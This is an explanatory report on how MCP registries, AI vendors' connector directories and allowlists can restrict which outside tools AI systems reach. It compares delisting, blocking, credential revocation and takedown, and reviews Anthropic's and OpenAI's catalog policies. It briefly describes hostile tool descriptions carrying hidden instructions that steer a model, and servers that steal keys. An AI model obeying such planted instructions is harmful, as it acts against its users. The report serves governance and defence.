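# Tool registries, AI connector catalogs and allowlists as points for restricting what AI systems can reach

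## How an AI system comes to use an outside service

Tool registries, connector catalogs and allowlists are lists of outside programs through which an AI system can read data or take action, such as by searching a mailbox, querying a database or opening a support ticket. Some are public directories. Others belong to companies that sell AI assistants, or to employers that set rules for their staff's software. People use these lists mainly to find tools and to keep unsafe ones out. The lists also interest people who work on AI safety and governance, because if an AI system can reach a service only through a list, whoever keeps that list may be able to suspend access. How well this works depends on how the system connects to the service, because people can often run a private copy of the same program or type in its address without using a list.

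### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own produces only text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how an assistant without tools suggests a list of steps, which the user then carries out one by one, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. A tool call lets software do that work. The application around the model gives it descriptions of the available tools. The model then produces a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs, and the application sends the request to the program that offers the tool. The result goes back to the model, which continues from there. The model never contacts the service directly, so every call passes through software whose operator could configure it to refuse.

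The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for these exchanges, introduced in 2024 by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The project behind it is also called Model Context Protocol, and its introduction for newcomers compares the standard to a USB-C port, which connects many devices with one kind of plug. A program that offers tools over MCP is a server. Under the project's tools specification, each tool has a name, a description and a schema that defines its inputs. The AI application sends one kind of request to list a server's tools and another to call one of them. A sample call in Model Context Protocol's (2026) announcement of the July 2026 version names a tool called "search", passes it the query "otters", and includes the name and version of the calling application. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without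 a separate instruction for each. It recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, so an application can follow the protocol without asking anyone.

In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded (Model Context Protocol, *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). The fund's board decides on budgets and which projects to admit, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the technical direction. Model Context Protocol's governance page names two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who can veto any decision, and six Core Maintainers below them. Seats belong to individuals and no company has a reserved one, although the four maintainers who spoke at the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) came from Amazon Web Services,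 Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. New code and specification text carry the Apache 2.0 licence by default, which lets anyone build on them without asking permission. The maintainers therefore decide what the standard requires, but they cannot cut off a server they object to.

### Clients, local servers and remote servers

The client is the AI application that connects to servers, such as a chat assistant or a coding agent. Model Context Protocol's architecture guide calls this application the "host" and uses "client" only for the component inside it that holds the connection to one server. Vendors' manuals commonly use "client" for the whole application, and this looser sense is more useful for questions of control.

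A local server runs on the user's machine, usually as a process that the client starts from an installed software package, and it typically serves only that client. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and many clients reach it at a web address. MCP servers originally ran only on machines such as a user's laptop, according to Anthropic's help page on custom connectors. Whoever runs a remote server can switch it off for everyone at once, but the developer of a local server can't disable copies already installed on other people's machines unless the program depends on something the developer still controls.

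The route of a connection also affects where it can be blocked. According to a help page from the integration company Boomi, Claude connects to a custom connector's remote server from Anthropic's cloud, not from the user's device, whichever Claude app the person is using. If so, each such call passes through Anthropic's machines, where the company could block it. When a coding agent launches a local server on a laptop, the vendor has no comparable point in its cloud for blocking calls to that server.

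### An invoice server in five steps

Suppose a developer writes a server for reading invoices that customers keep in an online accounting service. This made-up example illustrates rules that apply to real servers. The server has two tools, one that finds invoices by supplier and date and one that returns the text of an invoice. The developer offers it both as an installable package and as a hosted copy at a web address.

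The developer first publishes the server by uploading the package to npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, and starting the hosted copy on rented machines. Anyone who knows the package name or the address can now use the server. The developer can withdraw either version, npm can remove the package, and the hosting company can shut down the rented machines.

Next the developer gets the server listed. The obvious place is the official MCP Registry, the project's public database of server descriptions, which is still in preview. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, an entry holds a unique name, the location of the package or the remote address, and instructions for running the server. The code stays on npm. The name must match a web domain or GitHub account that the developer has proved is theirs, so an impostor cannot list a server under the accounting company's domain.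 Other directories, known as subregistries, copy the entries and add their own ratings or security scans. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests that they fetch new data about once an hour. The developer can also submit the server to an AI company for its in-product catalog. Each operator can refuse or remove the entry in its own directory. For example, the official registry's maintainers can denylist an entry and withdraw it from public view, according to Model Context Protocol's launch post. None of the operators can stop the server from running, because people can use a server that isn't listed. The official registry excludes private servers, so an invoice server on a company's internal network would never appear there.

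The third step is to add the server to a client. A user can pick it from a catalog or enter it directly. According to Anthropic's reference page for its coding agent, Claude Code (undated, but mentioning version 2.1.296), the agent accepts a web address, a launch command or a block of settings written for another client. The user can decline to add the server, and her employer's administrator can set a policy that makes the client refuse it. The client's vendor decides what such policies can do. If a server is listed in a shared project's settings file, Claude Code blocks it until the user approves it, and the settings in a project copied from elsewhere cannot grant that approval.

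Because the invoices are confidential, the accounting service requires credentials before releasing them. With the local version, the user typically puts a key from the accounting service in the settings of the running process, as Model Context Protocol's authorization tutorial describes for local servers. With the remote version, the client normally uses OAuth, a standard that lets the user sign in and approve a limited token without sharing a password. In an organisation, an administrator may do this for everyone. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once and gives staff access through their existing login groups. The accounting service or whoever runs the login system can refuse to issue the credential or cancel it later. This stopping point is missing where a server requires no credentials, which the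 protocol permits; the June 2025 specification from Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorization optional. Where credentials do exist, they are often crude. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges in its current roadmap that existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens, which may keep working for a long time unless somebody cancels them.

The last step is the tool call. The user asks which of the printer's invoices are overdue, the model selects the search tool, and the client sends the request. The server checks the credentials, queries the accounting service and returns the answer. The user can deny the call if the client asks her first, and the client, the server's operator or the accounting service can each reject it. A company may also route traffic through a gateway, a checkpoint on its network. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, requests over the web include the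 tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without opening the message. This works only with remote servers, because a local server exchanges messages with its client inside the user's machine, then sends the accounting service an ordinary request with no MCP header.

### Delisting, blocking, revocation and takedown

People speak loosely of "removing" a server when they may mean any of four interventions, each of which acts on a different step.

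| Intervention | Step it acts on | Who can carry it out | Effect on the invoice server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting: removing an entry from a directory or marking it as deleted | Listing | The operator of that directory | New users no longer find it there |
| Blocking: making a client refuse the server | Adding, and later attempts to load or connect | An administrator or the client's vendor | That client refuses it; other clients still accept it |
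| Revocation: cancelling credentials | Credentials | The accounting service or the operator of the login system | The server still runs but can fetch no invoices with them |
| Takedown: removing the code or shutting down the running server | Publication | The developer, npm or the hosting company | The package no longer downloads, or the address no longer answers |

Taking down the server in this example requires both closing its web address and removing its package from npm. Closing the address stops the remote version from working for every client at the next call. Removing the package prevents new downloads but leaves installed copies in place.

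When the official registry delists a server, it marks only the server's description as "deleted". The package on npm and the hosted copy are unaffected, though the status can make delisting look like a takedown. According to the registry's guide, subregistries may prefer to drop such servers from their own indexes.

Deleting a stored token does not revoke it. When a user removes a remote server from Claude Code, the program deletes the tokens it stored for that server but does not cancel them with the system that issued them, so any other copy of a token stays valid. A separate logout command cancels the tokens where the issuer supports it. How much work revocation takes also depends on how the developer built the server. If each customer supplies a personal key, the accounting service must find and cancel every key, but if the developer holds a single key for all customers, the service only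 has to cancel that one.

### Four conditions for a chokepoint

These steps involve three kinds of list. A public registry, such as the official MCP Registry, is open to any publicly available server that follows its rules, and Model Context Protocol's *Moderation policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A vendor catalog is the list of reviewed connectors that an AI company shows inside its own product. Anthropic said in July 2026 that Claude's catalog had over 950 servers. An allowlist names the servers that a client may load, and an organisation usually writes it for the clients it manages. Only the allowlist is designed to restrict access. Registries and catalogs help people find servers, and they restrict access only where a client accepts no unlisted servers.

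A chokepoint is a place that most access passes through and where the operator can block that access. This report uses four conditions, drawn from the steps above, as a working test of whether a list is a chokepoint. No standards body has adopted them.

1. Most access passes through the list. Anthropic's 950 servers look few beside the 10,000 active ones that the MCP project counted in December 2025, though the two counts come from different months and probably rest on different definitions. What matters is the share of use, and a catalog with a tenth of the servers could still carry most of the calls. Some tool use avoids MCP altogether: the maintainers' roundtable of April 2026 took up the claim that agents working through a computer's command line have made the protocol less relevant.

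2. The operator can identify what to stop. This means both recognising that a server is harmful and recognising the same server when it turns up as a package, as an address or under another name. Self-description is weak evidence. The specification warns that the name a server reports for itself may not be unique, and it requires clients to distrust a server's own notes on how its tools behave unless they already trust the server.

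3. The stop takes effect on those already connected. An operator who hides an entry from new users has done nothing about last month's users, who have the address saved and a valid token. Controls that act on each call do better here. Under the July 2026 version of MCP every request over the web travels on its own, with no standing session, so a gateway that learns of a ban can apply it to the very next request.

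4. The operator is willing and entitled to act. An employer has clear authority over the software on its own laptops. An AI company can change its own client but not a rival's. The official registry's maintainers may remove entries that break their policy, yet they describe their capacity for active moderation as limited. Willingness is a separate matter from authority, since a removal can cost the operator users or start a dispute with the developer.

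A list has to meet all four conditions. A catalog that reviews every connector carefully still controls little if most users add servers by address. Whether a list meets the conditions also depends on whose access is in question. An employer's allowlist might meet all four for the invoice server on an employee's company laptop but fail the first on the same employee's home computer.

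## The view that a public registry should list servers and remove few

The Model Context Protocol project advises makers of AI applications to use subregistries, which make their own selection of servers, instead of reading the official MCP Registry directly. The registry's maintainers never meant most access to pass through it. On this view, a public list should hold one accurate description of every public server, and whoever puts servers in front of users should choose which ones to show.

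When the Model Context Protocol project opened its registry in September 2025, companies and volunteers already ran their own directories. The project wrote at the launch that it did not want to take away from them, and it offered the registry as a "single source of truth" for others to build on. A developer would describe a server once, and every directory could start from the same facts. A public subregistry, such as the marketplace attached to one client, could then leave out servers its users didn't need, and a private one inside a company with strict security rules could admit far fewer.

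The maintainers also cite limits on what they can inspect and how much work they can take on. Because the registry holds no code, they leave scanning to package registries such as npm and PyPI and to subregistries that run their own checks. They point out in Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, as it stood in July 2026, that the registry depends on community support. Under the charter that Model Context Protocol published in April 2026 for the registry's working group, ranking servers or choosing between them for users is outside the group's scope.

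### What an entry holds and what its name proves

Each entry is a short file called server.json. *The State of MCP Registries*, by the security company SafeDep, reproduces the entry for SafeDep's own server. The entry points to a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. A client can use that entry alone to assemble the command that downloads and starts the server. Publishers can't edit a published version, so they have to publish a new one to correct a description. The registry adds a publication date and a status, and normally only the status changes afterwards.

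According to Model Context Protocol's authentication guide, a developer who logs in with the GitHub account "alice" may publish servers under names that begin with io.github.alice. A developer can instead prove ownership of a web domain by adding a record to the domain's settings or placing a file on the site. Only an organisation's owners may publish under its GitHub name. Ordinary members could once do so too, but the maintainers changed the rule so that a member could not overwrite the organisation's entries. According to Model Context Protocol's publishing guide, an npm package must also contain the name used in its registry entry, which stops publishers from listing a stranger's package as their own.

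These checks have limits. Some local servers come as a single downloadable bundle, for which the publisher must supply a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. According to the software company StackOne, the registry stores the hash without checking it and leaves the comparison to the client at installation. For remote servers, the registry at first required the web address to match the publisher's verified name. The contributor joelverhagen (2025) proposed dropping that requirement in *Remove namespace match validation for websiteUrl and remote URL*, and the maintainers accepted the change in November 2025. After that, a verified name still showed who had published an entry, but not that the same party ran the server at the address. SafeDep adds that typosquatting, the use of names easily mistaken for well-known ones, remains a problem. This is to be expected, since an impostor can truthfully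 prove ownership of a lookalike name.

### How an entry's status changes

Subregistries copy the list through the registry's API, then fetch only what has changed since their last update. A subregistry in the strict sense also offers the same API to its own users, so a client can read it the same way it reads the official registry. It may add its ratings and scan results to each entry as extra fields, as in a sample from Model Context Protocol.

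An entry has one of three statuses, which apply to a single version or to all versions of a server.

| Status | What it usually means | Default listing | Remote address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The server is in normal use | Shown | Reserved for this entry |
| Deprecated | The publisher may no longer maintain the server, though it may still work | Shown | Reserved for this entry |
| Deleted | The publisher has withdrawn the entry or the maintainers have removed it | Hidden, but available on request | Free for another entry |

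A code change in February 2026 let publishers change the status of their own entries. Model Context Protocol's *Publisher-managed "deleted" support* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that products get renamed, reach the end of their life or turn out to have security holes, and that package registries commonly let publishers signal this. Anyone with permission to publish an entry may move it between the three statuses in either direction and attach a message of up to 500 characters. Before restoring a deleted entry, the registry checks that no other live entry has taken its remote address. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* still told publishers that they could not delete a server. That answer is probably out of date, because StackOne reports that the registry's publishing tool had a "status" command by August 2026.

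The difference between "deprecated" and "deleted" matters to people who already use a server. The contributor stationeros (2026), in *fix*, initially proposed letting publishers reuse the addresses of deprecated servers. Preeti Dewani, a member of the working group, objected that a deprecated server may still be running for downstream clients. She said a publisher who wants to reuse its address should first mark the old entry as deleted.

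Letting publishers delete their own entries has also made the "deleted" status harder to interpret. According to the Model Context Protocol's guide for subregistries, the status typically means that a server broke the moderation policy and might be spam, malware or illegal. But a publisher can now set the same status for other reasons, for example because the company has changed its brand name. The accompanying message may give the reason, but it is free text that a program can't reliably sort. This makes little difference to a subregistry that drops every deleted entry, but an employer deciding whether to uninstall a server from its laptops can't tell from the status whether the entry was deleted because of malware or a rebrand.

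### What the maintainers remove and what they keep

Under the moderation policy, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not function. Illegal content includes obscene material, copyright violations and hacking tools. They remove malware regardless of its publisher's intent, and the terms of use from Model Context Protocol (2025) forbid sharing it even for research. The policy's examples of spam include one server submitted under several names and a server that only returns marketing copy. The maintainers keep servers that are low-quality or buggy, that duplicate others, or that have adult content or security vulnerabilities.

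Some of these lines look hard to draw. Security staff lawfully use hacking tools to test their own systems, and a moderator would have to separate obscene content, which is removed, from adult content, which is not. Oddly, the policy's list of things to remove omits impersonation, although the launch post gave it as a reason to flag a server and the terms forbid publishers from implying a false affiliation.

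The public registry keeps vulnerable servers listed because it leaves the job of judging them to subregistries. A maintainer who has only a description cannot tell whether a reported flaw is real or whether the next version fixes it. A subregistry that scans code can, and may hide the server or show a warning. The danger is that a subregistry will copy everything, assuming that somebody upstream has already filtered it. The maintainers warn against this assumption by promising next to no moderation.

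The policy leaves a larger gap for anyone who hopes to limit what AI systems can do, because it gives no ground for removing a lawful, working server over what it lets an AI system do. If the developer of the invoice server added a tool that pays invoices without asking anyone, the entry would still comply. The maintainers judge whether an entry is honest and legal, so someone else has to decide whether an AI system should have the tool.

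An open registry also collects duplicate entries. SafeDep blames automated publishing for many of them and reports 64.7 million duplicates for only 1,691 distinct packages. That total is hard to believe. Model Context Protocol's *Admin Operations*, a guide for the registry's moderators, gives a default limit of ten publications per user per day. At that rate, nearly 18,000 people would have to publish the maximum every day for a year to reach the total. Duplicates may still be a real problem, and SafeDep proposes a vetted subregistry that prioritizes security. The company has an interest in recommending this, but its proposal accepts the maintainers' design and leaves the vetting to someone downstream.

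### Who removes entries, and how often

Maintainers with administrator accounts handle removals. According to the Model Context Protocol's guide, they run a script that "soft deletes" the server, which changes its status but leaves its description in place. If they have to erase the text itself, usually for legal reasons, they edit the entry and can change everything except its name.

At the launch, Model Context Protocol announced a power to denylist entries and withdraw them from public view. The later policy is weaker, because a deleted entry normally stays readable through the API, and the maintainers overwrite or erase it only in extreme cases, such as when the description is unlawful. The February 2026 change brought practice somewhat closer to the launch post by leaving deleted entries out of the default listing. Deletion also doesn't work as a denylist for addresses, because it frees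 a remote address for use in another entry.

One good reason to keep deleted entries readable is that a subregistry that requests only recent changes would otherwise miss the deletion and keep showing its own copy. An entry marked "deleted" arrives with the other changes, so the subregistry can act on it. In October 2025, the maintainers struggled with how to handle an exception, a server whose name was itself illegal. The meeting notes from Model Context Protocol (2025) record several ideas for announcing such an erasure, including a news feed and, as a "hacky solution", an email to everyone who follows changes to the API.

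According to the Model Context Protocol's FAQ, anyone who finds a malicious server should first report it to the package registry that holds the code, then open an "Abuse report" issue on the server registry's GitHub page. A publisher who disagrees with a removal can appeal in the same place, giving the server's name and explaining why it does not meet the criteria for removal. The policy includes no deadline for decisions and no separate appeals body, so the maintainers presumably review their own removals.

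Few people are available for this work. In April 2026 the working group had four active members and met for half an hour a week. Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP and Radoslav Dimitrov of Stacklok led it. Adam Jones of Anthropic and Toby Padilla of GitHub, both maintainers at the launch, had moved to emeritus membership. Model Context Protocol's charter puts moderation tools and community flagging in the group's scope. Its measures of success cover uptime, the share of popular servers in the registry and the number of subregistries that use the data, but they include no target for how fast the group takes down a malicious entry.

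It is unclear how many entries the maintainers have removed. The policy, the moderators' guide and the charter give no figure and describe no individual cases. The software developer Portel's *MCP Registry Security Analysis* (2025) looked at 100 entries in October 2025 and found all of them marked "active", but a sample of that size could easily miss rare removals, and publishers could not yet delete entries themselves. Since February 2026 the registry has recorded the time of each status change. An outsider could use those records to count deletions, but not to tell whether moderators or publishers made them.

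The registry was also still in preview in July 2026, and its maintainers warned that they might reset its data. In October 2025 they had frozen the API against breaking changes and discussed what a full release would need. The requirements in the Model Context Protocol notes include a service guarantee (perhaps with paid staff on call), several working subregistries, and at least one major client using the registry in production. In April 2026 the working group still classed the full release as an idea without a target date.

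### What delegation achieves when subregistries ignore the status

Before the MCP Registry launched, a member of the team behind NuGet, a public registry of code packages, raised a problem with removing harmful servers in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*. An ordinary package registry can take down a harmful package itself, but the MCP Registry feeds other directories, so how soon users are safe depends on how often each directory checks for changes. A slow directory could keep listing a dangerous server, and the registry's maintainers couldn't make it update sooner.

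Someone from the project replied that because the registry does not host code, the responsibility for pulling malicious code falls to npm, PyPI and the others that do. They called this thinking "perhaps naive / insufficient" and conceded that the project would probably also need some way to manage removals centrally. Without long-term staff, that would have to be automated or rely on the community. The NuGet employee had also asked for a public log of deletions. The person replying welcomed the idea, but no design for it existed.

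How well delegation works depends on the kind of server. Suppose a new version of the invoice server steals its users' keys. If npm removes the package, new installations fail everywhere at once, whichever directory people used to find it and whatever status that directory shows, so deleting the listing from the central registry would add little. Remote servers have no package registry behind them, and outside scanners cannot read their code, so the maintainers can delegate only to the subregistries.

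A subregistry that checks every hour might show the harmful server for up to an hour after the maintainers delete it. One that ignores the deleted status will show it indefinitely. The project's guide leaves that choice to subregistries, and the project has given itself no means to object. In Model Context Protocol's *Generic Registry API Specification*, the functions for changing a status are optional, so another registry can follow the shared standard without offering them. Under the terms of use, publishers place their descriptions irrevocably in the public domain, so subregistries can keep and republish them. Some directories keep copies on principle. Glama's *Backing up the MCP ecosystem* (2025), for example, commits that directory to backing up every open-source MCP project.

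GitHub's registry is an example of delegation in which the subregistry does select servers. A publisher who has listed a server in the official registry must email GitHub to ask for inclusion, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*. A developer who posts as Wolfe-Jam (2025) spent months trying to find out how this works. In November 2025 a GitHub employee told him that the list was curated by hand and would begin to sync with the official registry within days. In May 2026 he still counted about 97 servers. GitHub later replied that staff still admit each new server manually, after which new versions should arrive automatically from the official registry.

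GitHub's staff therefore do most of the filtering when they admit servers. A spam entry that the official maintainers had not deleted would probably not appear in GitHub's registry. An entry's deletion status matters more after admission, because updates are automatic and a server that was harmless when GitHub's staff approved it may turn malicious in a later version. The reply describes how new versions reach GitHub but does not mention whether deletions do.

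Weak deletion limits the harm from mistaken removals, an advantage the maintainers do not stress. If every subregistry and client had to honor deletions, four people with half an hour a week could make a server disappear from most of the market, and a mistaken removal would do as much damage as a justified one would prevent. As it is, a subregistry that thinks the maintainers were wrong can keep the entry. This will seem too lax to someone who mainly fears malware, but someone more worried about a central censor will see it as the purpose of the design.

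The official registry's "deleted" status serves as a warning, and an employer that runs a private subregistry can use it to block servers. The employer can drop deleted entries as soon as it learns of them and configure its staff's clients to accept servers only from the subregistry.

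## The view that AI vendors should curate what their assistants offer

The company that makes an AI assistant can set stricter requirements for servers than the official registry's maintainers can. It controls the client, so it can test a server's tools under the same conditions as its customers, and it can pay staff to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI both run catalogs of outside services for their assistants, and both reject some servers that are lawful, functional and not deceptive.

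An invoice server that also pays the invoices could stay in the official registry, but Anthropic and OpenAI both bar software that moves money, so either company could keep it out of its catalog. That refusal applies to everyone who browses the catalog, including small businesses that have nobody to check servers for them. A vendor can also stop its assistant from recommending a server, and the change can reach every user at once because the recommendations come from the vendor's own product.

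However, both companies' products also accept servers that aren't in the catalog. A vendor's power comes partly from the list and partly from its control of the client, but the companies document the list in much more detail.

### What Anthropic admits to its directory

Anthropic calls an MCP server a "connector" when it appears in Claude. One directory of connectors serves the website, the desktop and phone apps, and Claude Code. Anthropic runs this directory independently of the official MCP Registry, so a developer who has published a server in the registry must also submit it to the directory before Claude's users can find it there.

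The directory policy that Anthropic (2026) published on April 15 covers much that the registry does not. Many of its rules concern the text the model reads. A tool's description must match what the tool does. It must not contain hidden instructions, push Claude to use other software the user didn't ask for, or direct Claude to fetch further instructions from elsewhere. A model chooses tools largely by reading their descriptions, so a misleading description can change what the model does before it calls the tool. The policy also forbids software from extracting Claude's memory or chat history, and it limits the data a server may collect to what its function requires.

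Unless Anthropic gives written permission, its directory excludes software that transfers money, cryptocurrency or other financial assets, or that carries out financial transactions for users. This rule restricts what software can do, regardless of its quality, so it excludes secure and honest payments servers as well as fraudulent ones, but allows a server that only reads invoices. The directory also excludes advertising and most tools for generating images, video or audio with AI. For finance, law, medicine and insurance, Anthropic's guidance of April 2026 added that connectors must not enable irreversible or high-consequence actions without the user's explicit confirmation.

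Anthropic relies partly on developers to report what their servers do. In November 2026, its submission form included seven policy acknowledgments, one about financial transactions. The company then scans each submission automatically for policy compliance, and a person reviews some submissions. A payment tool could be listed if the developer didn't disclose it and the scan missed it. Anthropic doesn't explain in its submission guide how the scan works, so it is hard to judge how likely the scan is to catch such a tool.

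The official registry has stricter identity requirements than Anthropic. To use a domain-based name in the registry, developers must prove that they own the domain. Anthropic's policy requires developers to own or control the addresses their software connects to, but Anthropic does not ask for that proof.

### Verified and community connectors

The directory's labels reflect two levels of review. Anthropic lists a new connector as "Community" by default once it has passed the automatic scan. If the company's systems flag the connector as highly useful to Claude's users, it may get a slower review, in which people run a functional test of each tool. Developers can't apply for this second review.

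| Label | What Anthropic has checked | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Reviewers have tested the tools, and the connector met the directory policy at the time | A checkmark |
| Community | Anthropic has screened the connector but not reviewed it in depth | A "Community" label, and a reminder before connecting |
| Custom | Nothing, because the user or an administrator added the server by its address | A "Custom" label, in most cases |

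The connectors that look most useful therefore get the closer review, though they are not necessarily the most dangerous. This makes sense if reviewers have little time, since a fault in a popular connector affects more people. But a person may never closely review a little-used connector that can delete a company's files.

Anthropic has changed what it says about whether verification covers security. In June 2026, its *Connector verification* described verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security". In a July copy of its *Connectors directory*, Anthropic promised a review for security, reliability and compatibility. By November, it described testing for quality and compatibility only, and added that verification "isn't a security audit". Anthropic gives no reason for the new wording, which could reflect a narrower review or a more careful description of the same one.

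Reviewers may still look at security. A verified connector must meet the directory policy, which includes security rules, and Anthropic reserves the right to test any listed software for vulnerabilities. But users can no longer take the checkmark as Anthropic's assurance that a server is secure.

The label affects only a few of a connector's features, such as whether it may show embedded websites inside the chat. Once a user connects a community connector, its tools have the same capabilities and access as those of any other connector she authorizes.

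### Changes after the review

Anthropic's policy provides for initial and ongoing reviews, but it is unclear what the ongoing reviews involve for remote servers. The developer runs the server and can change its tools at any time. According to a July 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, developers did not have to resubmit after such changes, and there was "no scheduled re-review". Claude picked up the new tools the next time it connected. By December, Anthropic had removed the statement about scheduled re-review but still let developers change tools without resubmitting.

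The two statements are compatible if "ongoing" means that Anthropic reviews software again after a complaint or an automated flag. The company's terms fit this reading, since they let it test listed software at any time but don't require it to monitor any.

Anthropic treats plugins more strictly than remote servers. A plugin in Claude's directory is a package of files, which may include a local server, taken from the developer's code repository. Each new version goes through the same validation and security scan as the first submission, and if it fails, the directory keeps serving the last version that passed. Anthropic can do this because it has the plugin's files. With a remote server, it can see the list of tools and the responses to calls, but the code stays on the developer's machine.

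If the invoice server enters the directory with only its two reading tools and the developer adds the payment tool a month later, the connector then breaks the policy, but somebody has to notice. Anthropic has usage data that could help. It counts calls to listed servers at its own proxy, a relay that the traffic passes through, and shows developers the number of calls and the error rate for each of their 15 busiest tools. A heavily used new tool would appear in those figures, but Anthropic presents them as a service to developers and does not mention using them to enforce the policy.

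Under the terms in force in June 2026, Anthropic may remove software from its directories "at any time for any reason" without liability to the developer. Examples of reasons include user complaints, security concerns and changes in Anthropic's policy. The terms set no notice period and provide for no appeal. In an emergency, Anthropic can therefore act on a suspicion without first having to prove that a server is malicious, but the same terms also permit unfair removals.

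### Recommendations inside the chat

Claude also uses the directory for Suggested Connectors, recommending a connector during a conversation when it seems relevant to the user's task. Every entry is automatically eligible, but Claude never suggests custom connectors. A user who asks about overdue invoices might therefore learn of the invoice server without searching for it. Delisting the server should end these recommendations for all of Claude's users, though Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

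Automatic eligibility also weakens the case for curation because it means Claude may recommend community connectors, which Anthropic has not reviewed in depth. The company could suggest only verified connectors and leave the rest for people who search for them. Its closer review would then matter more, but people might miss new connectors that could help them.

When an AI vendor stops recommending an app, it mainly protects people who haven't connected that app yet. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* explains that Claude can bring an app the user has already connected into a conversation without being asked. An existing connection doesn't depend on a recommendation.

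How much a listing matters probably depends on how much trouble it saves. Front, which makes customer-service software, had a server that worked in Claude before the directory listed it. According to *The MCP server is now listed in the Claude directory* (Javier, 2026), customers had to set up a developer app in Front and enter the connection details in Claude before the listing, but afterward they only had to log in. Delisting a server like that would bring the extra work back, and many casual users would give up. The effect is smaller for a service such as Archive, which was still waiting for its listing in August 2026. Archive told users that every client needs only a name and an address to connect to its server.

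Even a modest obstacle can matter when many people use the catalog. Anthropic claimed in an undated post, *Observability for developers building connectors*, that millions of people used the directory's third-party connectors every day. It didn't say how many people used custom connectors, so the directory's share of all use is unknown.

### OpenAI's directory and developer terms

OpenAI's current directory lists "plugins", which are packages that may contain an MCP server, written instructions for the model, or both. ChatGPT shares the directory with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These plugins are a different product from the ones that OpenAI closed in 2024. OpenAI calls a connection to an outside service an "app", as it did in its older documents.

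Before submitting a plugin, a developer must verify their identity, as an individual or on behalf of a business. If the server requires a login, the developer must also supply a demo account with sample data. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, as they stood in November 2026, require a separate entry for every operation that the model can call. A plugin may not offer one general-purpose tool that runs operations the reviewers never saw. Without this rule, a developer could submit a single harmless-looking tool, and reviewers would learn little about what the plugin can do.

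OpenAI excludes money transfers, cryptocurrency transfers and investment trades, much as Anthropic does. Its list of forbidden goods is longer than Anthropic's and includes weapons, prescription drugs and gambling. Plugins may sell physical goods but not digital ones, and the customer normally pays on the seller's own website. Plugins may not carry advertising, and OpenAI does not approve those that mainly act as unofficial connectors to somebody else's service. A developer's useful server for a popular accounting service might be rejected for that reason, even if it were safe.

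The guidelines allow OpenAI to remove an approved plugin that it later finds in violation. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (December 17, 2025) are broader and allow removal at any time for any reason. OpenAI may also immediately suspend or end its agreement with a developer after a material breach, when an app exposes anyone to a risk of liability or harm, or to comply with the law or a government request. Developers may appeal removals and other enforcement actions.

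These terms also apply to apps outside the directory, including custom connectors that users create in ChatGPT's developer mode, a setting for adding and testing MCP servers. The ban on money transfers and OpenAI's right of removal therefore apply to servers that nobody submitted for review. Anthropic's directory policy and terms cover only software that developers submit to its directories.

A contract of this kind is hard to enforce against a server that OpenAI has never examined. The terms bind whoever creates the app, who may be an administrator who typed in the address of another company's server. That server's operator may never have agreed to any terms. OpenAI also accepts no obligation to monitor apps, and its *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) states that the company does not vet or certify custom apps.

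The company does apply some technical checks to them. It blocks known malicious domains, screens the text that servers supply to the model, and moderates tool calls. These checks support the view that AI companies should control what their assistants reach, but they don't require a catalog, because they work whether or not the directory lists the server.

### What happens to users who are already connected

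Anthropic does not state in its directory policy, its terms or its guide for published listings what happens to connected users when it removes an entry. It does say that when a developer moves a listed server to a new address, users who connected earlier keep using the old address and their login still works. Claude then shows the connection as a custom connector because it no longer matches the listing. So an existing connection doesn't need a matching entry in the directory. Connections might also keep running after Anthropic removes an entry, but Anthropic could handle a malicious server differently from a change of address.

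Anthropic has the technical means to cut those users off. According to its *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, Claude's website and apps reach custom servers from Anthropic's cloud, and calls to listed servers pass through its proxy. Anthropic also stores the tokens for remote connectors. It says that it deletes a token when a user disconnects, but doesn't say whether it does so when it removes a connector from the directory.

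Anthropic is clearer about adding a server by its address. Anyone who has the address can add it as a custom connector "whether or not it's in the directory", and the company makes no exception there for servers it has removed. Anthropic said in December 2026 that who can do this depends on the plan. People on individual plans can add custom connectors to their own accounts, but only one on the free plan. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to add the connector for the organization, although an Enterprise plan can also give other members that right. An employee who wants a delisted server back therefore needs someone with authority to agree.

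Anthropic also supports offering two versions of a connector. A developer may list one in the directory with safe, widely suitable settings and give enterprise customers an unlisted address for another with greater permissions. Those customers add the second version as a custom connector, which Anthropic has not reviewed.

OpenAI describes a stronger power, a "kill switch" that lets it immediately disable an app it suspects is malicious or finds in violation of policy. It can also remove the app from its directories, prevent anyone from invoking it again and notify the administrators of affected companies. This goes beyond delisting, because preventing future calls would stop connected users as well as new ones. OpenAI describes these steps for "interactive apps", which it equates with custom apps built on MCP, so they seem to extend to unlisted servers.

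The whitepaper describes what OpenAI can do when it removes an app, but doesn't commit OpenAI to doing it every time. If an app is removed from the directory for a less serious reason, such as being unreliable or selling digital subscriptions, OpenAI's terms and whitepaper don't make clear whether people who had already connected the app could keep using it.

OpenAI doesn't explain whether the kill switch would disable a Codex plugin's local server that is already on someone's laptop. Codex caches installed plugins on the user's machine and records there whether each one is enabled. OpenAI also warns administrators that the controls for custom connectors in ChatGPT do not directly govern Codex's command-line and code-editor versions.

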